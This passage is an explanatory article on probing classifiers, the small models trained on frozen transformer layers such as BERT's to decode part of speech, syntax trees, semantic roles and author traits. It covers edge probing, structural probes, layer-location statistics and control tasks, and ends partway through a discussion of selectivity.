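# Probing classifiers for linguistic and social information in transformer layers

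## What a probing classifier is and what it is trained on

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal vectors of a larger language model, which stays fixed. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain information about the property. By training one probe per layer, researchers can see where in the model that information is present. The method dates from the mid-2010s. Researchers have mainly used it to study what models such as BERT learn about grammar and meaning from raw text, but it works just as well for traits of the person who wrote a text or the person it describes.

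In the sentence "The dogs bark at night", "bark" is a verb, but on its own it could also be a noun, as in the bark of a tree. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns the sentence into a list of vectors and revises that list in each of its twelve layers. This gives thirteen vectors for "bark", including the one before layer 1. Researchers can train a separate linear probing classifier on the vectors from each stage, using thousands of words whose part of speech is already known, and measure how often each classifier gets the part of speech right.

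*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports this experiment on English text. At layer 0, before other words have influenced a word's vector, the classifier was right 89.99% of the time. The vector for "bark" is nearly the same in every sentence at that layer, so the classifier can do little better than pick the tag each word usually takes, which is enough to get close to 90% in English. GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context altogether, gave 90.49%. Accuracy rose to 93.80% at layer 1 and 95.76% at layer 2, peaked at 96.95% at layer 6, and fell to 96.09% at layer 12. Context therefore adds about seven points between layers 0 and 6, which removes roughly seven errors in ten.

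### Inside BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that works on tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. The model treats a common word as one token and splits a rarer word into several, called subwords. For example, it might split "untagged" into "un", "tag" and "ged". Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to. Each layer then uses self-attention to update every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from all positions, to the left and to the right, and passes the result through a small network. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The base version has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters; the large version has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters.

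BERT's main training task is to fill in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict each original token from the final hidden state at that position. Some of the selected tokens are left unmasked because the mask symbol doesn't appear when people later use the model on real text. In a second task, the model has to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). Neither task uses part-of-speech labels, so a linear classifier's ability to recover parts of speech from the model is an empirical finding.

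Researchers freeze BERT's parameters and train only the probe. Fine-tuning, the usual way to apply BERT, trains all of its parameters further on labelled examples. This would change the hidden states being measured, and a good score would only show that BERT can be trained to identify parts of speech. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without influencing it. Freezing also saves computation, since the vectors from one pass through the model can be used for any number of probes.

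### The set-up in symbols

Belinkov (2021) gives a notation for the method in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review. The original model f maps an input x to an output y and produces the representation fₗ(x) at layer l. The probe g learns to predict a property z from fₗ(x), using a probing dataset of pairs (x, z). For "bark" at layer 6, fₗ(x) is a vector of 768 numbers and z is "verb".

A linear probe has the form

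g(h) = softmax(Wh + b), with h = fₗ(x),

where the matrix W and the vector b hold the only numbers that training changes. The product Wh + b gives one score per label, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With 17 part-of-speech tags there are 13,073 numbers to learn, against BERT's 110 million. The problem is also convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The score that researchers report comes from sentences the probe did not train on.

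What kind of quantity is that score? It is tempting to call it the amount of information about z in the layer, but Alain and Bengio show why this can't be right. Each layer computes its output from the layer below and from nothing else, so by a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, a layer taken as a whole can never hold more information about the input than its predecessor. Probe scores nevertheless rise with depth. Part of what they measure is how conveniently the network has arranged the information for a linear classifier. (A single word's vector is a slightly different matter, because attention really does bring in news from the other words.)

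### Choices that move the score

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a probing experiment by its task, encoder and classifier, and say that a comparison should usually vary only the encoder or only the classifier. In practice, studies differ in all three and in smaller details, and these differences may explain why two studies seem to disagree.

Liu and colleagues chose linear probes to measure what is *easy* to extract. A small neural network extracts more. On ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT, their linear probe scored 29.37 out of 100 at spotting grammatical errors, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.45. A probe that could also combine information across neighbouring words scored only slightly higher, at 48.90, so the cue must have been in the single word's vector in a form that a linear map could not pick up. On a harder task,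 naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the same three probes scored 67.50, 78.80 and 84.96. Here the probe that could use neighbouring words computed some of the structure itself, so its score partly reflects its own power. Belinkov reports an ongoing disagreement over which probe to prefer. Some researchers warn that a complex probe may find features the network doesn't use, while others reply that only the strongest available probe gives a fair estimate of what the vectors contain. Control tasks and description length address this dispute by adjusting for the probe's own power.

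Parts of speech belong to words, but hidden states belong to tokens, so when the tokenizer splits a word, researchers must choose how to represent it with one vector. Devlin and colleagues used the first subword when they tagged names, Liu and colleagues used the last, and others average the subword vectors. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) tried nine methods on two multilingual models and found that the choice can determine the result. For the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, with twelve possible labels, the first subword in multilingual BERT gave 33.0% accuracy and the last gave 90.7% at the same layer. Finnish marks case with an ending (*talo* is "house", *talossa* "in the house"), which is in the last subword.

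Later comparisons gave similar results for word forms. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), the last subword gave better results than the first in 98% of the tasks. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), the last subword scored 82.57% on the multilingual model mT5, against 75.28% for the average. The choice matters less in English, because multilingual BERT splits only 14.3% of English words, against 67.3% of Finnish ones, and it makes little difference for recognising names in any language. The 2023 paper also reports that the gap between first and last subword is widest in the low layers and narrows in higher ones. In a language like Finnish, a study that uses first subwords will therefore tend to show a steeper rise in performance across the layers than one that uses last subwords, even with the same model.

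A researcher can train a probe on one layer at a time or on a learned weighted sum of all the layers. In Liu and colleagues' part-of-speech experiment, the probe trained on the weighted sum scored 97.02%, slightly above the best single layer. This score measures what a probe can extract from all the layers together. Finding which layers hold the information requires probing them separately or examining the learned weights.

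Accuracy is a good metric when the labels are fairly balanced. It misleads when one label dominates, as in name recognition, where a classifier that labels every word "not a name" is right most of the time. In such cases, researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Either metric needs a baseline for comparison, since 60% accuracy is poor on a yes-or-no question but impressive on a choice among twenty.

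### Properties and their labels

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) groups ten probing tasks into surface, syntactic and semantic ones. Two further kinds of probing task concern people.

| Kind of property | Example text | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | "What are you doing out there?" | 5 to 8 words long |
| Syntactic | "bark" in "The dogs bark at night" | verb |
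| Semantic | "The dogs barked all night" | past |
| Author attribute | a blog post by a 24-year-old woman | age 20 to 29, or female |
| Described gender | "My mother drove the bus" | female |

The last two are easy to confuse. If a son wrote the sentence about the bus, a probe for the author's gender should predict "male" and a probe for described gender should predict "female" from the same words. Conneau and colleagues put tense under semantics, and they concede that the boundary between syntax and semantics is somewhat arbitrary.

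Labels can be wrong, and a probe learns the errors too. Conneau and colleagues took many of their labels from an automatic parser. When one of them checked 200 sentences per task by hand, the parser was right on only 84% of those for the top-level structure task. An encoder they had trained to reproduce the parser's trees scored over 89% on that task, higher than the parser's own accuracy, because it had learned to repeat the parser's mistakes.

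### From image models to BERT

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on static word vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" a year later, in work on image recognition. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, their probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. This happened even though the network was not trained to make its middle layers easy to classify from.

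In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied vectors that represent whole sentences. Some of these were plain averages of word vectors. A classifier predicted sentence length from the averages with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common length. Nobody had designed the averages to encode length, and averaging would seem to discard it. To test whether certain words gave long sentences away, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy barely dropped. The likely explanation is that the more vectors are averaged, the closer the result lies to zero, so the classifier could use the vector's size to predict length.

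Conneau and colleagues found something similar. One of their tasks was to tell whether someone had replaced a word in a sentence with an unsuitable one, such as "ploy" with "spoonful". A probe on a recurrent encoder with random weights and pretrained word vectors reached 73.3% accuracy. After the same architecture was trained on English-French translation, the probe reached 73.2%. A good probe score is therefore not necessarily evidence that the network learned anything in training.

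Liu and colleagues extended the method to BERT in 2019, and Belinkov published a review two years later. The procedure has changed little since. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, still describes it as freezing the model, computing representations and training a lightweight classifier on them.

### Differential privacy

If a researcher's probe can recover an author's age from a hidden state, so can anybody else who gets hold of that hidden state. This is one reason to compare models trained with and without privacy noise. NIST, the US standards agency, in announcing its 2025 guidelines on the subject, described differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. The basic definition concerns a randomised procedure M. It is ε-differentially private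 if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result. The odds can change by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A smaller budget means a stronger guarantee and more noise.

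Researchers can add the noise to a language model's text, gradients or hidden states. Word-level privatization replaces each word with a random neighbour before anyone uses the text. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients, which training uses to update the model's parameters. Noise can also be added directly to the hidden states before their owner shares them. "One record" is a single word in the first case, a training example in the second and one person's vector in the third, so two studies with the same value of ε may provide quite different privacy guarantees.

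### Decodable, or used?

A probe's score is evidence of whether z is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from fₗ(x). Belinkov stresses that the score doesn't show whether the model uses z. BERT was trained to fill in masked words and the probe to name parts of speech, and the procedure never checks whether BERT's own predictions depend on what the probe found. For example, sentence length was decodable from the averaged vectors of Adi and colleagues, though no step of the averaging used it. To learn whether BERT uses the fact that "bark" is a verb, a researcher has to intervene on the model, for example by removing that information from the hidden state and checking whether BERT's predictions of the masked words change.

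## Decoding syntax and meaning from BERT's layers

Language-processing software has often worked as a pipeline. One program tags parts of speech, the next uses the tags to parse the sentence, and later programs find names, work out who did what to whom, and match pronouns to what they refer to. In 2019, researchers used probes to look for this sequence inside BERT, and many came to believe that its layers follow the same order, with grammar in the lower or middle layers and meaning higher up. But in later work, *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) judged the evidence for this inconclusive, and *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) found that the layer where BERT appears to perform a task depends partly on the length of the context in each example.

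### Edge probing

A part-of-speech probe assigns one label to one word's vector, but many facts about a sentence concern a phrase or a relation between two phrases. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which puts all of these facts into one format by treating each as a labelled edge in a graph whose nodes are stretches of text.

Given the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", for example, the task might be to name the role that "strawberry ice cream" plays in the eating.

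1. The frozen model processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for every token.
2. The probe receives only the vectors inside two marked spans, "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". It never receives the vector for "I".
3. A learned linear map shortens each vector to 256 numbers. Each span has its own map, because the useful information in a verb may differ from the useful information in its object.
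4. The probe gives each token in a span a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors. Three tokens become one vector r₂, and "eat" becomes r₁.
5. A small neural network takes r₁ and r₂ together and gives every possible label its own probability.

In symbols, the last step is

P(label) = σ(W · MLP([r₁, r₂]) + b),

where MLP is a network with two layers and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so an example can have several correct labels or none. For tasks that concern a single span, the probe leaves out r₂.

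The restriction in step 2 matters most because roles depend on the whole sentence, and the probe can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has already encoded it in the marked vectors. Human annotators have marked the spans, so the probe doesn't have to identify "strawberry ice cream" as a phrase, and its scores are therefore not comparable with those of a full parser.

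Tenney and colleagues built eight main tasks in this format. The table gives an example of each, with F1 scores for BERT-large. The scores without context come from a probe on the model's input vectors, before any word has influenced another. The scores with context come from a probe on a learned mixture of all the layers.

| Task | Marked text | Label | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
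| Part of speech | "brand" in "a global brand" | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" | organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | the one who acts | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it" | same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
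| Semantic proto-roles | "pushed" and "Mary" | aware of the act, and other attributes | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context closes about three quarters of the gap to a perfect score for dependencies, but less than a third for proto-roles. Similarly, among semantic roles, context adds 18.3 points for core roles closely tied to grammar, such as the one who acts and the thing acted on, but 10.0 for roles such as purpose and cause. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encode syntax better than higher-level meaning. However, the tasks also differ in size. The part-of-speech probe had 2.1 million training examples, and the proto-role probe had 7,600.

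Relations gain 26 points from context, which seems to contradict the general conclusion, but a single word can identify a relation, as "caused" does for cause and effect wherever it appears in a sentence. When Tenney and colleagues gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it captured more than 70% of the improvement from ELMo's context. Coreference reaches 91.4, but on a harder set BERT-base scored 54.9 and BERT-large 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points for the larger model. That set has sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where the probe must decide whether "they" means the characters or the audiences, and grammar alone isn't enough to tell.

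Tenney and colleagues tested how much of ELMo's improvement over a context-free probe came from training and how much from nearby words. A copy of ELMo with random weights above the input layer beat the context-free probe, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement. A probe that could combine each word's context-free vector with those of its immediate neighbours closed 72% of the gap between the context-free probe and ELMo, and using two neighbours on each side closed 79%, so most of what context contributes is local. ELMo did better than these local probes on distant pairs, though, and its F1 on dependencies was only seven points lower for words with eight tokens between them than for adjacent words.

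Tenney and colleagues also found that, with BERT and GPT, a learned mixture of all the layers beat a combination of the input vectors and the top layer by one to three points on average. They inferred that the most relevant information was in the intermediate layers.

### Two ways to locate a task

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, followed up on that hint. They froze BERT-base and BERT-large, trained edge probes for the eight tasks in the table, and calculated two statistics to locate each task in the layers.

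The first statistic comes from the mixture itself. For each task, the probe's input for token i is

hᵢ = γ · Σₗ sₗ hᵢ,ₗ, with l running from 0 to L,

where hᵢ,ₗ is the token's hidden state at layer l, L is the number of layers, and γ is a learned scaling factor. The mixing weights sₗ are positive and add up to one, because a softmax produces them from learned numbers. Training sets these weights together with the rest of the probe. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under the weights:

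centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ.

Different distributions of weight can have the same centre of gravity. It would be 12 if a probe put half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14, or if it spread its weight evenly over all 25 levels of BERT-large, from 0 to 24. To tell such cases apart, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also measured how far the weights were from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when all layers have equal weight and grows as the weight gathers on a few of them.

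Mixing weights show which layers a probe draws on when it can use all of them, but not how early the probe could have succeeded. Probing each layer separately doesn't fully answer that either, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and a higher layer may discard some of what a lower layer held.

The second statistic therefore uses cumulative scoring. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of probes P₀, P₁, …, P_L for each task. P₀ has access to layer 0 alone, P₁ to a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to P_L, which has access to everything. The gain from layer l is

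Δₗ = F1(Pₗ) − F1(Pₗ₋₁),

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (Σₗ l · Δₗ) / (Σₗ Δₗ), with l running from 1 to L.

Suppose a model has four layers, and the cumulative F1 is 0.60 at layer 0 and 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 at layers 1 to 4. The gains are 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.30. The sum of the gains weighted by layer number is 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0 = 0.42, so the expected layer is 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.4.

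Suppose the scores were plain accuracies and no example went from right to wrong as layers were added. Then 1.4 would be the average layer at which the probe first got an example right, counting only the examples that it needed context to get right. This excludes the 60% that it got right at layer 0 and the 10% that it never got right. With F1 this interpretation is only approximate, because F1 isn't an average over examples.

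### What the two statistics found

These are the values for BERT-large.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |

The expected layers are close to the classical order. Parts of speech come first, then the two parsing tasks with entities between them, then semantic roles, and finally the three tasks that depend most on meaning. The centres of gravity also put parts of speech lowest, and they put coreference highest. The other tasks' centres of gravity differ little, and those for proto-roles and relations are lower than the one for constituents. Tenney, Das and Pavlick nevertheless saw a consistent trend in both statistics,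 and the finding is known by their paper's title.

The two statistics can differ by more than eight layers for the same task. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while most of the mixing weight was on layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to the many easy examples whose labels a probe can guess from shallow cues with only a little context. Harder examples require higher layers, but there are fewer of them, so they affect the average less.

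The expected layer and the centre of gravity also differ because of how they are defined. The expected layer comes from cumulative scoring, which credits an example to the first layer that makes it solvable. If layer 3 is enough to identify a subject, layer 14 gets no credit for it, even if the same information is much easier to extract there. The centre of gravity comes from the mixing weights of a probe with access to all the layers at once, and training puts the most weight where the features are most useful across easy and hard examples. In the tasks with concentrated weights, the largest weights were on or just after the highest layers that still improved performance. Dependencies can have an expected layer of 5.69 and a centre of gravity of 13.75 because many of them become decodable early, while the information is easiest to extract in later layers.

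The semantic tasks were harder to locate. For proto-roles and relations, the gains continued through nearly all the layers and the mixing weights were close to uniform, so their centres of gravity were near 12, the value for an even spread. The proto-role value of 12.72 reflects this spread and does not place proto-roles at layer 13. For entities, the probe classified many examples correctly at layer 1 and the rest gradually over the higher layers. Recognising that a capitalised word is a name is easy, whereas telling a place from an organisation may take more of the sentence.

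Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open why semantic information is so spread out across BERT's layers. BERT may have trouble forming the right abstraction for these tasks, or semantic information may be inherently hard to localize. The labels may also combine several skills. Proto-role labels, for instance, range from whether a participant was aware of an event to whether it existed afterwards, and there is no obvious reason why the same layers should supply both.

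### When a later layer revises an earlier reading

Because averages over thousands of examples can hide what happens in a single sentence, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also followed the probes' predictions layer by layer in individual sentences. In one, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" is slang for beating an opponent soundly and "toronto" means the team.

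In the lower layers of BERT-base, the entity probe favoured labelling "Toronto" as a place with a government, such as a city or a country. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probe had settled on the label for the thing acted on, which fits Toronto as the object of "smoked". Tenney, Das and Pavlick report that the entity probe changed between layers 3 and 7 from place to organisation, the correct label for a sports team.

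A strict classical pipeline identifies the entity first and then assigns its role, so a mistake in the first step stays in the output. In this example, the role was settled first and the type of entity changed later. Tenney, Das and Pavlick took this as evidence that BERT can use high-level information to revise a low-level decision. The timing fits that account but doesn't establish it, because the two probes were separate classifiers and nobody removed the role information to see whether the entity label would still have changed.

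The second example shows a similar revision in "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of an organisation. The part-of-speech probe first labelled "today" as a common noun, then switched to proper noun in layers 3 to 5. The entity probe switched from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and from layers 6 to 9 the role probe began to favour the label for the one who acts. These changes followed the classical order, unlike those in the first example, so the pipeline describes an average tendency from which single sentences may depart.

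### Parse trees as distances

Edge probing breaks a parse tree into separate links and checks the label of each. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's vectors encode the whole tree as a pattern of distances.

A dependency tree connects each word to the word it depends on. Stanford NLP's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are neighbours, but the chef was out of food, not the store. In a common form of the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "chef", "ran" and "to". The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of the links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

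A structural probe is a matrix B that transforms the hidden states so that distances between them match distances in the tree. The squared distance between words i and j is

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training chooses B to minimise the average absolute difference between this quantity and the number of links between the two words, over all pairs of words in each training sentence. B is the same for every sentence. Hidden states hold much besides syntax, and without B, differences in topic or word meaning would dominate the distances. B can shrink the directions that encode those differences and keep the ones that reflect the tree.

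Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. It may be geometric. In the tree, a word with three dependents is one link from each of them, and the dependents are two links from one another. For ordinary distances to match these counts, the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of its dependents, which is impossible. Squared distances can match them if each link has its own perpendicular direction of length one, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of links between them.

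To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree from the predicted distances for a new sentence. This tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the percentage of links in the tree that are correct. The chef sentence has eleven words, so its tree has ten links, and getting eight right would score 80%. A second probe used the squared length of each transformed vector to predict the word's depth in the tree, with the main word, or root, at depth zero. The test sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper text.

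| Vectors | UUAS | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0 followed by a random network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half of the links right, because so many English words depend on a neighbour. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, scores 59.8%, and its trees were mostly simple variations on that chain. A fair estimate of what training contributed is therefore about 23 of BERT-large's 82 points.

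When Hewitt and Manning limited how many dimensions the matrix B could keep, scores stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024. The tree seems to occupy a small part of the available space. All three models needed about the same number of dimensions, despite their different sizes and designs.

The best layers in the table are more than halfway up, at 7 of 12 in BERT-base and 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large. The BERT-large layers are far above the expected layer of 5.69 for dependencies but fairly close to the centre of gravity of 13.75. The edge probe labels links that annotators have supplied, while the structural probe has to find the links itself. Despite this difference, the agreement with the centre of gravity makes sense, because the structural probe and the mixing weights both favour layers where the information is easiest to extract, regardless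 of where it first appeared.

Hewitt and Manning deliberately tested a strict hypothesis, that syntax is present as a simple geometric property of the vector space. They acknowledged that a neural network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse more accurately, but a more powerful probe couldn't have tested this hypothesis. Their probe still learns from human-made trees, so it finds the directions that best match the structure linguists chose.

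### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, used a simpler method to look for an order among BERT's layers. They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base, using the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues. Each probe received one vector for the whole sentence, the hidden state of the special marker at the start of the input.

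| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Which listed word occurs | surface | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
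| Tense | semantic | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| One word replaced | semantic | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Two clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Jawahar and colleagues summed up the results as surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top, a summary that many later writers repeated. The surface tasks do stand apart, with scores that peak at layers 3 and 4 and then fall steeply. The syntactic and semantic tasks are much closer together, and only the replaced-word task peaks at the top layer. Tense scores highest at layer 9, but its scores from layer 5 to layer 12 are all within 0.5 points of that peak, so there is little reason to single out one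 layer for tense.

Jawahar and colleagues repeated every measurement on a copy of BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the probe on the random copy predicted sentence length with about 91% accuracy, 21 points better than the probe on the trained model, so training had made length harder to extract from that layer. They suggested that the trained model stores more complex information and, as a result, retains less about basic features such as length. For top-level phrases, the trained model was 39.5 points ahead at layer 7. A falling score at high layers can therefore be a result of what the model has learned.

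They also tested phrases without training a probe. They built a vector for each of 3,000 phrases from its first and last words, then used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors into ten clusters without using the phrase types. They scored how well the clusters matched the true types, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.38 at layer 1 and fell to 0.16 at layer 8. By this measure, phrase types are most distinct in the lowest layers, lower than the syntactic tasks would suggest. Clustering reflects the largest differences between vectors, so it can miss a small difference that a trained probe could pick out.

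In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues tried to rebuild BERT's sentence vector from context-free word vectors, each combined with a code for the word's place in the sentence. They compared several codes, including the word's position from the left, its position from the right, and its path through the parse tree. From layer 5 upwards, the parse-tree code gave the closest approximation. At layer 12 its mean squared error was 0.0278, against 0.0305 for position from the left and 0.0340 for paths through random trees. The advantage over word order is modest. However, the result doesn't depend on a classifier trained to predict trees, so it usefully complements the structural probe.

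Their last test concerned subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. Jawahar and colleagues replaced the verb with BERT's mask symbol and trained a probe on each layer to predict from that position whether the verb should be singular or plural.

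With no attractors, the score rose only from 90.89 at layer 1 to 95.68 at layer 8. With one attractor, it rose from 40.43 to 75.66 between the same layers. A score below 50 on a two-way choice suggests that the probe was relying on the wrong noun, and the higher layers largely corrected this. With three or four attractors, layer 9 scored highest, though it reached only 48.85 with four. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs its deeper layers to track long-distance relations.

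## Controls that test what a probe's score means

A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer predicts a word's part of speech with 97.2% accuracy. This could mean that ELMo learned to represent parts of speech, but the probe may instead have memorised each word's usual tag, or ELMo's architecture may produce useful vectors without any training. Researchers have developed controls to test these alternatives and others, and the controls change how some layer-by-layer results should be interpreted. For example, part of the apparent loss of grammatical information in a model's top layers is a loss of information about word identity.

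### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task it can solve only by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the Penn Treebank, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. Nothing about English predicts the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. On words absent from its training data, it can do no better than guessing.

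This is a control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding each word's parent in the dependency tree. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

| Real task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
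|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent word | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent word | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear part-of-speech probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The layer mainly helps the probe memorise, so the deeper probe's 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Even the linear probe recovers 71.2% of the random tags. When predicting each word's parent in the syntax tree, the deeper probes are three to five points more accurate than the bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix. Hewitt and Liang inferred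 that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about the tree, and that a researcher might reasonably accept lower selectivity to obtain it.

A smaller probe can be nearly as accurate and much more selective. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%. Penalising large weights also increased selectivity, as did training the part-of-speech probe on fewer sentences. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably increase selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

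Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer to 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity to help predict the part-of-speech tag. They did not settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

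In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the design of control tasks. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a simple lookup table gets every known word right. They also asked why researchers should prefer probes that are bad at memorising, when memorising words is part of knowing a language.

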